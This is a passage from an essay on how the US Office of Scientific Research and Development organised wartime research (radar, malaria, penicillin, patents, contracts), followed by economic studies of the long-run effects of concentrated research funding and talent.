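The usual reply is that scientists should not have such control, because nobody elected them. Oppenheimer said something close to this to Teller, and it is a strong point. Fuchs and Hall took such control when each decided privately who else should have the bomb, and their choices helped to arm Stalin.

But the reply depends on elected officials being in control, and most of them were not. Bush told Roosevelt that defending the budget before a congressional committee would be "ruinous" to secrecy. Albert Engel, a congressman from Michigan, threatened to raise the matter on the floor of the House before he relented. Truman had tried to investigate the project as a senator, and officials had turned him away. He did not get a full briefing until nearly two weeks into his presidency. In any case, the Chicago scientists had not claimed the right to decide. Franck's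 committee wanted the country's highest political leaders to weigh the question, and Szilard petitioned Truman to make the decision himself.

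## The Office of Scientific Research and Development: contracts and a spread of projects

The atomic bomb was one of dozens of projects that OSRD began. The fission contracts it handed to the Army were worth $19 million, under 4 per cent of the $536 million OSRD spent on research. The rest paid for work on radar, rockets, explosives, submarine detection, medicine and many smaller problems.

Gross and Sampat argue that people who want to copy wartime research should often look to OSRD instead of the Manhattan Project. Groves had to make one product for one customer, and the armed forces could use it without changing much about how they fought. OSRD worked for many branches of the Army and Navy, and sometimes for the Allies, all with different needs. Some of these users had to learn new ways of fighting before the equipment was useful to them. Gross and Sampat think OSRD's task was closer in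 these respects to present-day problems such as climate change and pandemics, but that its methods suit acute emergencies best.

### An agency without laboratories

Bush took a one-page proposal for the NDRC to Roosevelt on 12 June 1940. The new committee had eight members, no other staff, and money from the president's discretionary budget. At its first meeting, on 2 July, the members decided to pay universities and firms to do the research instead of doing it themselves. This was a radical choice, because the federal government had paid for very little outside research except in agriculture. Earlier schemes had stalled over how to reconcile scientists' wish for autonomy with taxpayers' right to know where the money went.

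The NDRC signed over 200 contracts in its first year, but its remit did not cover medicine and it could develop a new weapon only to the point of showing that it worked. Roosevelt created OSRD on 28 June 1941 to fill these gaps and made Bush its director. According to the US National Archives' Prologue Magazine, the NDRC could then only advise and assist Bush. Roosevelt also set up a Committee on Medical Research (CMR) alongside the NDRC. Bush had been reluctant to take on medicine because he thought doctors had "more feuds than the rest of the population", and he agreed only when he was sure of Roosevelt's support.

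Spending rose from $6.2 million in the financial year 1940–41 to $39.6 million in 1941–42 and $142.5 million in 1942–43. The final total was over $536 million (more than $9 billion in 2022 prices), a little over a quarter of what the Manhattan Project had cost by the end of 1945. Gross and Sampat count more than 2,500 contracts, but the three groups they list (about 1,500 from the NDRC, 570 from CMR and 100 for fission) add up to about 2,170, and their short summary of the research gives 2,200. At its peak OSRD had about 1,500 people, including 850 full-time paid employees and many volunteers. They managed the work of tens of thousands of scientists.

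### How a project began

Ideas for NDRC projects came from its own scientists, the armed services and Allied governments. A small section of specialists, working with military officers, turned each idea into a proposal that named possible contractors and estimated the time and cost. The committee voted on proposals every week, and Bush made the final decision. He could also approve urgent requests immediately. He judged projects first by whether they would help win the current war, so he put the atomic bomb ahead of advanced rockets, which he expected to matter in a later war.

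Military users knew what they lacked but did not always know what was possible. Bush's favourite example was the proximity fuze, a tiny radio set inside a shell that detonated it close to an aircraft. He described it in his foreword to the paperback of OSRD's official history, *Scientists Against Time* (Baxter, 1968). The radio had to survive being fired from a gun and then sense its target within a fraction of a second, and Bush admitted that the idea had looked absurd. British scientists started the work and left the electronic version to the Americans, who eventually made millions of the fuzes. Bush thought such a device would never have come through ordinary military channels, and he called OSRD's independence from the services its essential feature. Its scientists had to work closely with officers to learn their problems while remaining free to propose things no officer had requested.

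At CMR, by contrast, laboratories proposed their own projects, as they would to a peacetime agency, while the services' needs determined which diseases and injuries mattered. More than thirty committees, with hundreds of medical researchers among them, graded the proposals by letter, and CMR usually followed their advice. Such panels are now routine in medical research, but nobody in the field had used them on this scale before. When nobody proposed work on an urgent problem, CMR's members approached suitable researchers themselves.

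To find contractors, the NDRC surveyed universities in the summer of 1940 and listed their laboratories, staff and current research in what its officials called "the Bible". They made a similar survey of industry after Pearl Harbor. When placing contracts, they looked for whoever could start with the fewest new people, buildings and machines, and gave little weight to cost or to sharing the money fairly.

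By October 1941, two months before the United States entered the war, OSRD's work already involved 78 per cent of the country's leading physicists and 52 per cent of its leading chemists. These figures come from Irvin Stewart, the NDRC's executive secretary, who identified the leading scientists from the directory *American Men of Science*. Although the figures do not show how much time each person gave, they suggest why Gross and Sampat find that OSRD was shorter of people than of money. Because so many leading physicists were already involved, OSRD could not have recruited many more with a larger budget.

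OSRD could review a project within a week. It then sent the contractor a letter of intent, and work nearly always began weeks or months before anyone signed a contract. The contractor agreed to study a problem and report by a certain date. The contract stated the aim in general terms and left the method to the researchers. In a December 1945 letter quoted in *The Counterproductive Management of Science in the Second World War* (Owens, 1994), Bush explained that neither side knew what the research would find or how much it would cost, so the government could not write a specification or invite competing bids. It paid for the researchers' time whether or not they solved the problem.

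OSRD kept some control by making the contracts short. A typical one might last six months, on the informal understanding that OSRD would extend it if the work was going well. An official who doubted a project could let its contract lapse without having to prove that the contractor had failed.

Finally, OSRD sought to make sure that nobody lost money by helping. Under a principle that the historian Roger Geiger describes as "no-loss and no-gain", it repaid the direct costs of research and added an allowance for overheads such as buildings and administration. Repaying overheads was new, and it mattered to a university that had to house hundreds of extra people. MIT charged an overhead rate of 50 per cent on its smaller contracts. Firms, unlike universities, could hope for profits later. The wartime Harvard Crimson article *NDRC Led by Conant Formulates Research* reports the official assumption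 that a firm should make its money from production, not from the preceding research.

### Two patent clauses

The first NDRC contracts gave the committee sole power to decide who would own any invention, on the principle that the public should own what it had paid for. Several companies refused to sign. According to Stewart, they objected that the NDRC wanted a firm to take its best people off company work and put them, at cost, on a problem the firm might have invested in for years. If they then invented something, perhaps by slightly adapting an earlier product, the government could stop the firm from using it and license it to a competitor.

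After long negotiations the NDRC wrote a second version, known as the "long form". It gave the contractor the first right to patent an invention and the government a permanent free licence to use the invention for military purposes, though the NDRC had wanted a licence for every government purpose. Contractors had to report all their inventions, and if they chose not to patent one, the government could.

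Under OSRD's two patent clauses, a firm that brought its own knowledge could keep its patents, and the government usually owned inventions from a laboratory it had built from nothing. OSRD kept the original clause, the "short form", where it had supplied much of the equipment and staff, as at the big university laboratories, and for medical research, where custom was against patenting. When a bomb began to look possible, it moved the fission contracts from the long form to the short form, and all the contractors agreed.

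### From the laboratory to the front

OSRD also helped get its inventions made and used. Its Engineering and Transition Office looked for manufacturers who could build enough of a new device for a field trial, which might mean one radar set or several thousand rockets. Military testers working without expert help often misused the equipment or drew the wrong conclusions from their tests. OSRD therefore sent scientists to the front, at first to supervise trials and later to help troops use the finished equipment. The scientists had to stop soldiers from abandoning a device because of early faults or relying on it for jobs it could not do.

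Gross and Sampat trace these methods through four programmes. One was fission. The table gives their contract figures for the other three.

| Programme | Contracts | Value, $ million | Largest contractor | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radar | 183 | 156.9 | MIT, 64.9% | Over 100 radar systems |
| Malaria | 78 | 4.8 | University of Chicago, 15.8% | Chloroquine, too late for the war; an older drug in wide use |
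| Natural penicillin | 36 | 2.4 | Massachusetts Memorial Hospital, 66.6% of all penicillin contracts | Mass production |
| Synthetic penicillin | 18 | 0.4 | – | No usable process during the war |

### Radar in one laboratory

British and American engineers already knew how to detect aircraft with radio waves, but the sets that used very short waves were too weak for military use. In the autumn of 1940 a British mission led by Sir Henry Tizard brought the cavity magnetron to Washington. This device produced short waves at high power. The NDRC decided to build a programme around it at MIT, which had a few experts in the field and was close to the sea and Boston's airport.

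The new laboratory was named the Radiation Laboratory to disguise its purpose. It began work on 10 November 1940 with about twenty scientists, several months before MIT had a contract. By January the scientists were testing radar sets on the roofs of MIT buildings, and in February the Army asked for experimental sets for its aircraft. The staff grew to nearly 4,000. As the laboratory expanded, someone proposed dividing the work among several universities. The NDRC refused because it expected this to reduce efficiency and cause security and coordination problems.

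A radar set combines a transmitter, an aerial, a receiver and a display, and changing one often means changing the others. An aircraft set also has to fit the aircraft and be simple enough for a tired operator. MIT's scientists repeatedly improved the same basic technology, so they gained a great deal from working in one building. OSRD did separate out one large piece, the jamming of enemy radar, which had different aims and needed tighter security. Frederick Terman, an engineer from Stanford, ran the jamming work at Harvard with about 800 people.

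The laboratory's managers had expected to hand a working model to a manufacturer and move on, but few companies had the experience to take over from there, and those that did were busy with other war orders. Manufacturers began sending engineers to MIT to study a radar set and plan its production, and in later years some engineers followed a project from start to finish. MIT's researchers also went to the factories and the front. By 1945 the armed forces had ordered over $3 billion worth of radar, about twenty times what OSRD had spent on developing it.

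### Malaria in many

Quinine, the usual treatment for malaria, came from the bark of a tropical tree, and Japan's capture of Java in 1942 cut off nearly all of the American supply. The main substitute was atabrine, a German drug that American firms already made. Soldiers disliked it because it discoloured the skin, upset the stomach and was rumoured to cause impotence. Generals were reluctant to force them to take it.

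CMR paid for research on whether atabrine's side effects came from the drug itself or from how American firms made it, and on whether any other compound worked better. Chemists and doctors tested over 14,000 compounds in animals and 80 in people. A team could test one batch without knowing much about the others, so CMR could divide the search among universities and firms across the country. CMR needed a central record more than a central laboratory. Its staff standardised the tests, steered teams away from repeating one another's work, and circulated the results. Their final survey covered compounds from over 100 firms and institutions.

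Companies feared giving away their secrets. Many never signed a contract, perhaps because of the short-form patent clause, and submitted compounds only in confidence. William Mansfield Clark, who led the programme, wanted to protect those secrets. Bush and A. N. Richards, the chairman of CMR, wanted more of the results shared, and the argument lasted throughout the war.

The search found chloroquine, which became one of the most important malaria treatments of the post-war years but came too late for the soldiers, who took atabrine instead. After researchers showed in 1943 that atabrine was safe and effective, General Douglas MacArthur in effect ordered his troops to take it, and cases fell sharply by 1944. Better evidence about a drug the Army already had was therefore a more modest result than a new drug, but more useful during the war. Its benefit also depended on the Army's power to order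 soldiers to take the drug.

### Penicillin by two routes

Howard Florey and Ernst Chain's laboratory at Oxford had purified penicillin by 1939, but British companies were too stretched by the war to make enough for trials, so Florey went to the United States for help in 1941. CMR supported two approaches. Firms would try to grow the mould that produces penicillin on a huge scale, and chemists would try to work out the molecule's structure and make it artificially. Many people expected the chemists to need only a few months.

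The obstacle for natural penicillin was production, but CMR spent little on it. Richards and Bush met four drug companies, Merck, Squibb, Pfizer and Lederle, and worked to overcome their reluctance. CMR passed technical information between the companies, obtained waivers from antitrust laws that might have stopped them cooperating, and helped them get scarce equipment. The firms put in their own money, while most of CMR's penicillin money went to clinical trials. At first CMR controlled the whole supply of the drug, and hospitals received it free if they sent back detailed reports on each patient. CMR's advisers collected over 10,000 reports, which gave the Army good reason to want as much penicillin as it could get.

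The War Production Board then recruited about twenty firms to build large plants. Output had been about 40 million units a month in 1942, enough for some forty patients at a million units each. It reached 117.5 billion in June 1944, the month of the Normandy landings, and nearly 650 billion in June 1945. Over the same period the price of 100,000 units fell from $20 to under $1.

CMR brought in nine companies, two universities and a government department to synthesise penicillin. Several of the firms were already working on the problem, so CMR gave them token contracts with no money, mainly to let them exchange information and license one another's patents. The chemists failed because the molecule was harder to make than anyone had expected, there was too little penicillin to experiment on, and the British and American teams shared too little of what they knew. CMR closed the programme once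 the mould was producing enough penicillin. The chemistry was still useful in the 1950s, when companies developed new penicillins by modifying the natural one.

By the usual argument for parallel approaches, CMR did well, because fermentation worked and the failed attempt at synthesis cost only $0.4 million. But the work on synthesis may also have slowed fermentation. According to some accounts, companies hesitated to build fermentation plants because a cheap synthetic drug might make them worthless. DuPont did not face this risk at Hanford, where the government paid its costs. A firm that puts its own money into one method can lose much more if that method fails than a sponsor who backs several. Government help with building the plants reduced this risk for the penicillin firms but did not remove it.

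### When to concentrate the work

Gross and Sampat infer from these programmes that a funder should concentrate work when its parts depend closely on one another and spread it out when they can be separated. Radar and the design of the bomb were complex systems, so OSRD and then the Army gathered the researchers for each in one place. Drug testing was easy to divide, so CMR spread it out, while work on penicillin fell in between.

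Whether to fund one approach or several is a separate decision. The authors say it depends on how uncertain the solution is, how urgent the need is, and how much a team can learn by improving a single design. Uncertainty and urgency explain the five routes to bomb material. After the magnetron arrived, radar needed refinement more than a new principle, so OSRD mostly kept improving one line of designs. Fission research in 1942 was spread out and pursued several approaches at once. Malaria research was also spread out, but its managers tried to prevent duplication.

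The rule fits the cases well, partly because the authors derived it from them. They do not test it on any of OSRD's dozens of other programmes. Other explanations would also fit. MIT may have received the radar work because so few people in the country understood short waves, and drug research may have been scattered because the compounds belonged to scattered firms. The rule also cannot explain why one penicillin route succeeded and the other failed, since CMR spread both among several companies.

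OSRD's record is also stronger in development than in discovery. The magnetron and purified penicillin both came from Britain. Bush described British war research as split among many groups and funded largely through the military, but he did not mean this as criticism, because the British had made their system work and its results commanded respect. The British experience suggests that a country could produce these ideas without an agency like OSRD, though it may have needed one, along with American industry, to turn them quickly into millions of shells and doses.

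### Quarrels, trials and money

Bush had promised that his organisation would add to the services' own research without replacing it. The Naval Research Laboratory still saw it as a competitor, and he had to win over other Navy offices to get round the laboratory's objections. Public Health Service officials fought him for control of medical research. Inside OSRD, the radar and gun-control divisions disputed projects that fell within both their remits, such as guns aimed by radar. They settled one case by setting up a joint venture, and Bush decided another himself. The liaison officers between OSRD and the services changed jobs so often that the scientists regularly had to explain their work to newcomers, a problem that OSRD reduced but never solved.

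CMR also paid for drug and vaccine trials, sometimes on prisoners or people living in institutions. Modern rules would not allow what the researchers did. Gross and Sampat, who mention this in one sentence, praise OSRD in their case for the model for moving quickly from the laboratory to practical use. In medicine, some of that speed probably came from having subjects close at hand who could not easily refuse. A government copying the model today would have to do without such subjects.

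OSRD's money went mostly to a few places. MIT received $106.8 million, or 23 per cent of all contract obligations, and the California Institute of Technology nearly 17 per cent. The ten largest university contractors received over 61 per cent, and the ten largest firms about 12 per cent. This was partly because certain projects were deliberately concentrated: 94 per cent of MIT's money was for radar and 95 per cent of Caltech's for rockets and missiles. But ten states also received almost 89 per cent of the medical money, even though CMR had divided its research among many investigators.

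NDRC leaders expected criticism for this but decided that results mattered more. That was reasonable during the war, because building up weaker universities would have taken years. Blevins (2020), a historian of science, writes that OSRD's contracts favoured the industrial Northeast and universities that were already strong, and helped to entrench the same pattern of funding after the war. Economists have since used the uneven distribution to measure how wartime research affected the places that received it.

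### Who wrote the history

Much of what is known about how OSRD worked comes from the people who ran it. Stewart wrote the administrative history. James Phinney Baxter, the official historian, won a Pulitzer Prize for his, and OSRD supervised the series of volumes that followed. In his 1946 foreword to Baxter's book, Bush mentions "blocked programs, and futile efforts" but calls them incidents in a story of partnership. Gross and Sampat draw heavily on these accounts and warn that the authors had policy aims. Claims that the sections worked well together, or that the best ideas came from below, mostly depend on people's memories, unlike Gross and Sampat's counts of contracts and dollars.

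Owens read the contract files and found that engineering was often more important than science in the daily work. The most valuable skill, he found, was the ability to move comfortably among universities, companies, government offices and the military. If he is right, the hardest part of OSRD to copy would be its middle layer of people who could deal with all four.

Bush's own conclusions also had a political purpose. Gross and Sampat trace his 1945 warning about carrying wartime methods into "the very different conditions of peace" to his worry that officials would control science in detail. He also wanted to head off a proposal by Senator Harley Kilgore of West Virginia for a peacetime research agency under much closer government direction. Partly to counter Kilgore, Bush and other advisers drafted the letter in which Roosevelt asked for the recommendations that Bush gave in his famous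 report.

According to Carnegie Science, Roosevelt's letter to Bush asked how to share wartime knowledge, fight disease, support research and train young scientists. Roosevelt did not ask how to organise research in another emergency, and Bush's report hardly discusses the subject. Elsewhere, soon after the war, Bush called OSRD a "richly suggestive guide for other undertakings", without naming any of them. In 1968 he wrote that it would be a mistake to assume that an organisation that had worked once would work again under new conditions, but also a mistake to ignore it.

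Congress spent five years debating Bush's plan for one agency to fund basic research. In the meantime, the Atomic Energy Commission, the National Institutes of Health and the armed services took over most of the field. These mission agencies provided most of the federal research money that followed, and several kept OSRD's way of paying overheads and handling patents. Owens argues that the research contract caused much of what later disappointed Bush. It had let a small office in Washington use private laboratories quickly, without building its own. After the war many other offices could do the same, and research contracts multiplied beyond the control of the kind of civilian body Bush had wanted.

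## Statistical studies of concentrated funding and concentrated talent

Most American counties received none of OSRD's contract money, so economists can compare places that had a lot of war research with places that had little, and follow both for decades afterwards. Others have used historical shocks, such as the Nazi dismissal of Jewish professors and the collapse of Kodak, to study how much researchers gain from working near one another.

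### Patents after the contracts ended

In *America, Jump-Started*, Gross and Sampat (2023) asked whether a five-year surge in funding for applied research changed what Americans invented afterwards and where they invented it. They transcribed the records of all 2,254 OSRD contracts, added the Manhattan Project's patents, and traced 3,137 patented inventions to wartime funding. At the height of the war, the government funded the research behind nearly one in eight US patents, more than five times the pre-war share.

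They compared what they call clusters, meaning one field of technology in one county. Communications in Middlesex County, Massachusetts, which includes Cambridge and MIT, is a cluster. For each one they calculated the share of patents filed between 1941 and 1948 that OSRD had funded, and then estimated this equation for the years 1930 to 1970:

ln(patents) = Σ βₜ × ln(OSRD share) × (year t) + cluster effect + year effect + error

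The cluster effect removes permanent differences between clusters, such as Cambridge's long-standing lead in invention. The year effect removes anything that happened to all clusters at once, such as a recession. The coefficient βₜ then measures the extra patenting in year t associated with a larger OSRD share.

Heavily and lightly funded clusters grew in step until 1940, so the later gap did not simply continue an older one. The heavily funded clusters patented much more during the war, fell back when it ended, and pulled steadily ahead from the 1950s. Gross and Sampat report that a doubling of the OSRD share was associated with 20 per cent more patents by 1960 and 30 per cent more by 1970. They seem to read the coefficients directly as percentages, but a coefficient of 0.3 implies a gain of about 23 per cent for a doubling. In Middlesex, communications patenting rose nearly thirtyfold during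 the war, then returned to its pre-war level, and by 1965 was more than ten times that level.

Patents that cited OSRD inventions contributed almost nothing to the long-run growth, and OSRD's own contractors contributed only a small part. Growth followed a similar pattern whether or not the government kept funding a lot of invention in a cluster during the Cold War. Much of the growth came from firms that moved in from other places or fields and from firms that had never patented before, and the largest patent-holder's share of each cluster's patents tended to fall. Gross and Sampat conclude that the war left some places with enough skilled people and specialised firms to attract more, a process economists call agglomeration. The effect was about twice as large in counties with a leading university.

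The main weakness is that OSRD did not assign its contracts at random. Gross and Sampat reply that it chose projects for their military value and contractors for their speed, and paid little attention to what might sell after the war. Their reply is persuasive about OSRD's motives, but the laboratory that could start radar work fastest in 1940 may also have been best placed to profit from electronics in 1955, and similar growth before the war cannot rule this out.

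The entire effect also came from the 5 per cent of counties that had patented most in the 1930s. The study is therefore good evidence that wartime money strengthened existing centres of invention, but it gives no evidence that the money could create a centre where there had been little invention. Clusters with small OSRD shares lost ground after the war, which suggests that some of the growth elsewhere came from invention relocating. In 1980, counties with OSRD patents had roughly 90 per cent more employment in the related electrical industries, but Gross and Sampat have no pre-war job figures for comparison and cannot tell new jobs from relocated ones.

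They therefore also compared countries. After the war, US patenting in the technologies OSRD had funded most heavily grew over 50 per cent more than patenting in the same technologies in Britain and France. This is their best evidence that OSRD added to the national total. But Britain and France came out of the war much poorer, and the Pentagon spent heavily on electronics throughout the Cold War, so OSRD is unlikely to account for the whole difference.

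In *Coordinated R&D Programs and the Creation of New Industries* (2024), Gross and Maria Roche examine whether a coordinated programme can start an industry. As part of this line of research, they matched the staff of the MIT Radiation Laboratory and Harvard's radar-jamming laboratory to patents by hand. Gross and Sampat cite an earlier version of the paper among the work showing that coordinated wartime programmes laid the foundations of post-war industries. However, it is hard to generalise from radar, because the programme began with a working British invention, the magnetron, and there is no way to observe what would have happened with the magnetron but without the central laboratory.

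### The space race

The American space programme seems a good place to look for the same effect. NASA's budget rose from under 1 per cent of federal spending in 1961 to 4.4 per cent in 1966, and in 1965 private contractors employed about 90 per cent of the people working for the agency. *Moonshot*, a working paper by Kantor and Whalley (2023), estimates how this spending affected manufacturing in large urban counties between 1947 and 1992.

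NASA gave its money to firms that already had promising technology, and those firms might have grown anyway. Kantor and Whalley therefore needed a measure of space technology that did not depend on NASA's choices. They used declassified CIA reports on the technologies the Soviet Union was using in space after it launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in 1957. They then searched American patents from before 1958 for the same technologies. The matches identified which industries in which counties had the relevant skills before space race funding began. Kantor and Whalley compared the growth of those industries with that of others, before and after the race began.

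Industries with the skills the space race required had grown no faster than others before it. Afterwards, their employment, capital and output grew by about 35 to 50 per cent more, Kantor said in an interview for the American Economic Association's *Technological spillovers* (2025). Neither other industries in the same counties nor neighbouring counties gained measurably. Firms that won contracts hired more people and produced more goods, but did not become more productive.

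Kantor and Whalley's estimates of the overall return have fallen with each version of their paper. According to Gross and Sampat, a 2022 draft found faster productivity growth and a large fiscal multiplier, the extra output from each extra dollar of government spending. The 2023 working paper no longer found local productivity gains, and its multiplier was about 1.6, close to other economists' estimates for ordinary public spending. In the published article, Kantor and Whalley (2025) call the effects "only modest" and estimate a multiplier of about 0.3. Florida State University (2026), Kantor's employer, compares this with 0.6 to 0.8 for general government spending.

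The final figure deserves the most weight, since careful authors do revise their estimates in response to referees. But a number that can fall by four fifths in two years is too unstable to be a good basis for policy. The lack of wider productivity gains is the more reliable result because it survived the last revision. According to the working paper, however, it leaves out NASA's spending at universities and at its own research centres, effects outside manufacturing, and technology that spread abroad.

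The effects of OSRD's spending seemed to spread, while those of NASA's did not. Kantor's explanation is that the space programme "cobbled together ideas that were already existing" and sped up their development without adding much new knowledge. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Bush said something similar about the war, when OSRD drew on a backlog of earlier science. The two studies also measured different things, and a county can gain many new firms and patents without its average factory becoming more productive. In addition, OSRD did more of its work through universities, which train people who later leave for other employers, whereas NASA paid mostly firms.

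Local gains can also last a long time without research funding. Gross and Sampat cite work by Andrew Garin and Jonathan Rothbaum on counties where the government paid for wartime factories, many of them far from big cities. Those counties had more manufacturing jobs and higher incomes for decades. A factory may therefore raise a county's employment as much as a laboratory would.

### Do colleagues make one another better?

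In April 1933 Germany's new government passed a law that removed Jewish and politically unwelcome people from the civil service, which included the universities. Hans Bethe, a physicist who later ran the theoretical division at Los Alamos, lost his post at Tübingen. Over the next few years between an eighth and a fifth of the country's physicists, chemists and mathematicians lost their posts. Göttingen lost more than half of its mathematicians, while some departments elsewhere lost nobody.

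The economist Fabian Waldinger saw that this uneven loss was unrelated to how productive the remaining scientists were. In *Peer Effects in Science* (2012) he followed every physicist, chemist and mathematician at a German university from 1925 to 1938, and compared those who lost eminent colleagues with those who did not. If good colleagues raise one another's output, the scientists who remained at Göttingen should have published less. Waldinger found no evidence of such a drop, even where the lost colleague was among the best in the field.

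An earlier version of the paper did find an effect among scientists who had written papers together. Those who lost a co-author of average quality published about 13 per cent less in physics and 16 per cent less in chemistry. Collaborating on a problem therefore seems to have mattered much more than simply working in the same place. The study's main weakness is that a dismissal also freed a chair, a budget and a laboratory, which may have made up for the conversation that the remaining scientists lost.

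In *Quality Matters* (2010), Waldinger found that doctoral students in mathematics were less likely to publish their theses and had less successful later careers if their department had lost its best professors.

Waldinger's third study, *Bombs, Brains, and Science* (2016), compares the effects of the dismissals with those of Allied bombing, which destroyed some university science buildings and spared others. It follows German and Austrian departments until 1980. In the short run, losing 10 per cent of its scientists lowered a department's output by about 0.2 of a standard deviation (a measure of how much departments normally differ), and losing 10 per cent of its buildings lowered it by about 0.05. The bombed departments recovered, but those that had lost scientists were still behind decades later, partly because they went on to hire weaker scientists. The two losses are not quite comparable,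 because the dismissals came up to a decade before most of the bombing. Governments also found it easier to replace a laboratory than a Nobel Prize-winner, but that difference is part of the finding.

These results are compatible because the first concerned the output of each person who stayed and the last concerned the output of the whole department. A department that loses its best physicist loses the papers he would have written, even if everyone else works as well as before, and then has trouble hiring someone as good.

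The Berkeley economist Enrico Moretti reached a more favourable view of proximity in *The Effect of High-Tech Clusters on the Productivity of Top Inventors* (2021). He used American patents from 1971 to 2007 to follow more than 100,000 inventors. Those who moved to a city with more inventors in their field patented more after the move, and their output had not been rising before it. The elasticity was about 0.07, so doubling the size of the cluster raised an inventor's output by about 5 per cent. Moretti calculated that spreading American inventors evenly across cities would cut the national total of patents by about 11 per cent.

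The comparison is valid only if nothing else changed when an inventor moved. Inventors often move to take a better job, with better equipment and a bigger team. Moretti controls for differences between firms, but cannot easily control for a promotion within one. He also studied inventors who did not move. Kodak's decline after 1996 roughly halved the number of high-tech inventors in Rochester, New York. Inventors there who had never worked for Kodak or in photography went on to produce about a fifth fewer patents than their counterparts elsewhere. Moretti's elasticity implies a fall of only about 5 per cent. Either losing a cluster reduces output much more than joining one raises it, or something besides the loss of colleagues also reduced patenting in Rochester.

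Moretti's and Waldinger's results disagree less than they seem to. If the elasticity of 0.07 had held in German universities in 1933, a department that lost 15 per cent of its staff would have seen its remaining members' output fall by about 1 per cent, an effect too small to distinguish from normal variation in publishing. The types of work also differed. A mathematician in the 1930s could learn most of what he needed from journals and letters. An inventor in a modern city has other employers to move to, specialised suppliers and investors who know the field, few of which are available to an inventor who stays in a university department.

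Neither study describes a place like Los Alamos, where the director chose the problem and moved people between groups as it changed. The co-authors Waldinger studied are the closest comparison. If the findings carry over at all, they suggest that a sponsor gains most by bringing together people who will work on the same problem, and can expect rather little from just putting good people in the same town.

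### What a doubled budget buys

Gathering researchers in one place, or hiring many more of them, depends on their being available. Most research spending goes on salaries, and the number of trained researchers changes slowly. Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, compared American survey data on the pay of scientific workers with changes in government research spending. When the government spent more, pay rose significantly, especially for specialists close to defence such as physicists and aeronautical engineers. Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of what such spending achieves might be 30 to 50 per cent too high.

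Suppose a field has 1,000 researchers who each earn $100,000, for a wage bill of $100 million, and that a 10 per cent rise in pay attracts about 3 per cent more researchers (an elasticity of 0.3). The government then doubles the wage bill to $200 million. The bill is headcount times pay, so it is proportional to pay to the power of 1.3 (one for the pay itself and 0.3 for the extra people). Doubling the bill therefore raises pay by a factor of 2 to the power 1/1.3, or about 1.70, and headcount by a factor of 1.70 to the power 0.3, or about 1.17.

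The field ends up with about 1,170 researchers earning about $170,000 each. The government has spent an extra $100 million to gain about 170 people, or nearly $600,000 per person, because it has also raised the pay of the thousand already there. Private employers have to match the new salaries to keep their staff, so some of them will do less research. Goolsbee also warns that public money crowds out private invention in this way, even at firms that receive none of it.

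The result depends heavily on the elasticity. At 1.0, pay and headcount would each rise by 41 per cent. At 3.0, headcount would rise by 68 per cent and pay by only 19 per cent. The elasticity should be higher over ten years than over one, since students have time to choose the field, and higher in a small field that can recruit from larger neighbours, as people hope AI safety research can. Goolsbee's evidence is weakest on the long-run response, because year-to-year swings in spending are poor evidence of how many people would train for a field if they believed the money would last. Higher pay may also keep good people from leaving research, which a headcount at one moment does not show.

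During the war, OSRD's spending grew more than twentyfold in two years, but it did not have to outbid other employers on that scale. Scientists wanted to help, and OSRD's own rule was that nobody should profit from doing so. The draft gave them another reason to take the work. According to Gross and Sampat, OSRD set up an office for scientific personnel that handled, among other things, deferments for its contractors' employees. A young physicist who turned down radar work could expect to be drafted.

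So the money went further than it would today, but it was not what brought people into the work. The country also lost university teaching and the research that physicists put aside in 1940. A modern government that matched OSRD's budget without its powers would be closer to the example above, and would spend a good part of that budget on pay rises.

### Eleven thousand secrecy orders

Researchers who join a programme may still learn less from one another if the government hides what they find. Under wartime law, the US Patent Office could order an inventor to keep an invention secret, and it would then stop processing his application. It issued more than 11,000 such orders during the war and cancelled nearly all of them when the war ended. In *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (2023), Daniel Gross used these orders to study how compulsory secrecy affects later invention.

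Gross compared firms and fields that had received many secrecy orders with others that had received few, before and after the war. Firms moved their patenting away from the fields where the government had issued the orders, and they were still avoiding those fields in 1960, some fifteen years after the orders had lapsed. The secret inventions also led to fewer commercial products and less follow-on work by others. As far as Gross could tell, though, the orders kept sensitive technology out of public view, as the government intended.

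Officials chose the most militarily useful applications for secrecy, and demand for some of these inventions would have collapsed in 1945 anyway. Gross can only partly allow for this, and he cannot put a value on what an enemy failed to learn. He does show that the harm from secrecy keeps growing after the emergency has passed. Feynman complained that workers inside the project, at the Oak Ridge plant, did not know enough to do their jobs, while Gross's evidence concerns people outside it who could not build on work they had never heard of.

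### Why none of them can time a mission

Judging by these studies, a government that wants a new industry, or more invention in an already inventive region, should expect large local gains, some of them drawn from other places, but should not count on a general rise in productivity. It would do better to spend on people than on buildings, and should check how many trained people there are before doubling a budget.

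These studies measure patents, jobs and salaries, which are by-products of a mission. They do not show whether organising research like the Manhattan Project gets the job done sooner, which is what people who call for a new one want to know. Radar that reached the fleet a year early would have saved ships without adding to Cambridge's patent total. The synthetic penicillin programme missed its wartime goal altogether, but any patents its chemists filed count as much in Gross and Sampat's data as the patents on radar.

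A more basic problem is that comparing counties cannot measure the benefit of a successful mission, because all counties share it. The year effect in Gross and Sampat's equation removes whatever all counties had in common in a given year. If OSRD had shortened the war by two years, Nebraska would have gained as much as Massachusetts, and the year effect would have removed that gain from the estimate. Kantor and Whalley's study of the Moon program has the same problem. Whalley accepts this limitation, and told the American Economic Association's interviewer that people should judge a mission by how much they value completing it, rather than by spillovers.

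To measure how organisation affects speed, an economist would need many missions with similar goals but different kinds of organisation. Only one country built a bomb by 1945, and the German and Soviet projects differed from the Manhattan Project in too many ways to serve as controls. OSRD's dozens of smaller projects might make a better sample. Gross and Sampat's records give the value, subject, secrecy level, patent terms and end date of each contract. The economist would still have to find out when troops first received a working device, and allow for the likelihood that OSRD gave its most urgent projects its best people.

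## Comparisons with peacetime missions: space, cancer, energy, climate and COVID-19

Few peacetime missions have come near the wartime programmes in size. Apollo, which landed astronauts on the Moon, is the one most often named alongside the Manhattan Project, and American politicians have proposed both as models for energy research. Deborah Stine's 2009 report for the Congressional Research Service, *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*, compares the two with the energy programmes that the government had already tried. Its cost figures are in 2008 dollars.

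| Programme | Years | Total, $ billion | Yearly average, $ billion | Peak share of federal spending | Peak share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | 1942–46 | 22 | 4 | 1.0% | 0.4% |
| Apollo | 1960–73 | 98 | 7 | 2.2% | 0.4% |
| Energy research, peak years | 1975–80 | 40 | 7 | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Energy research, whole period | 1974–2008 | 118 | 3 | 0.5% | 0.1% |

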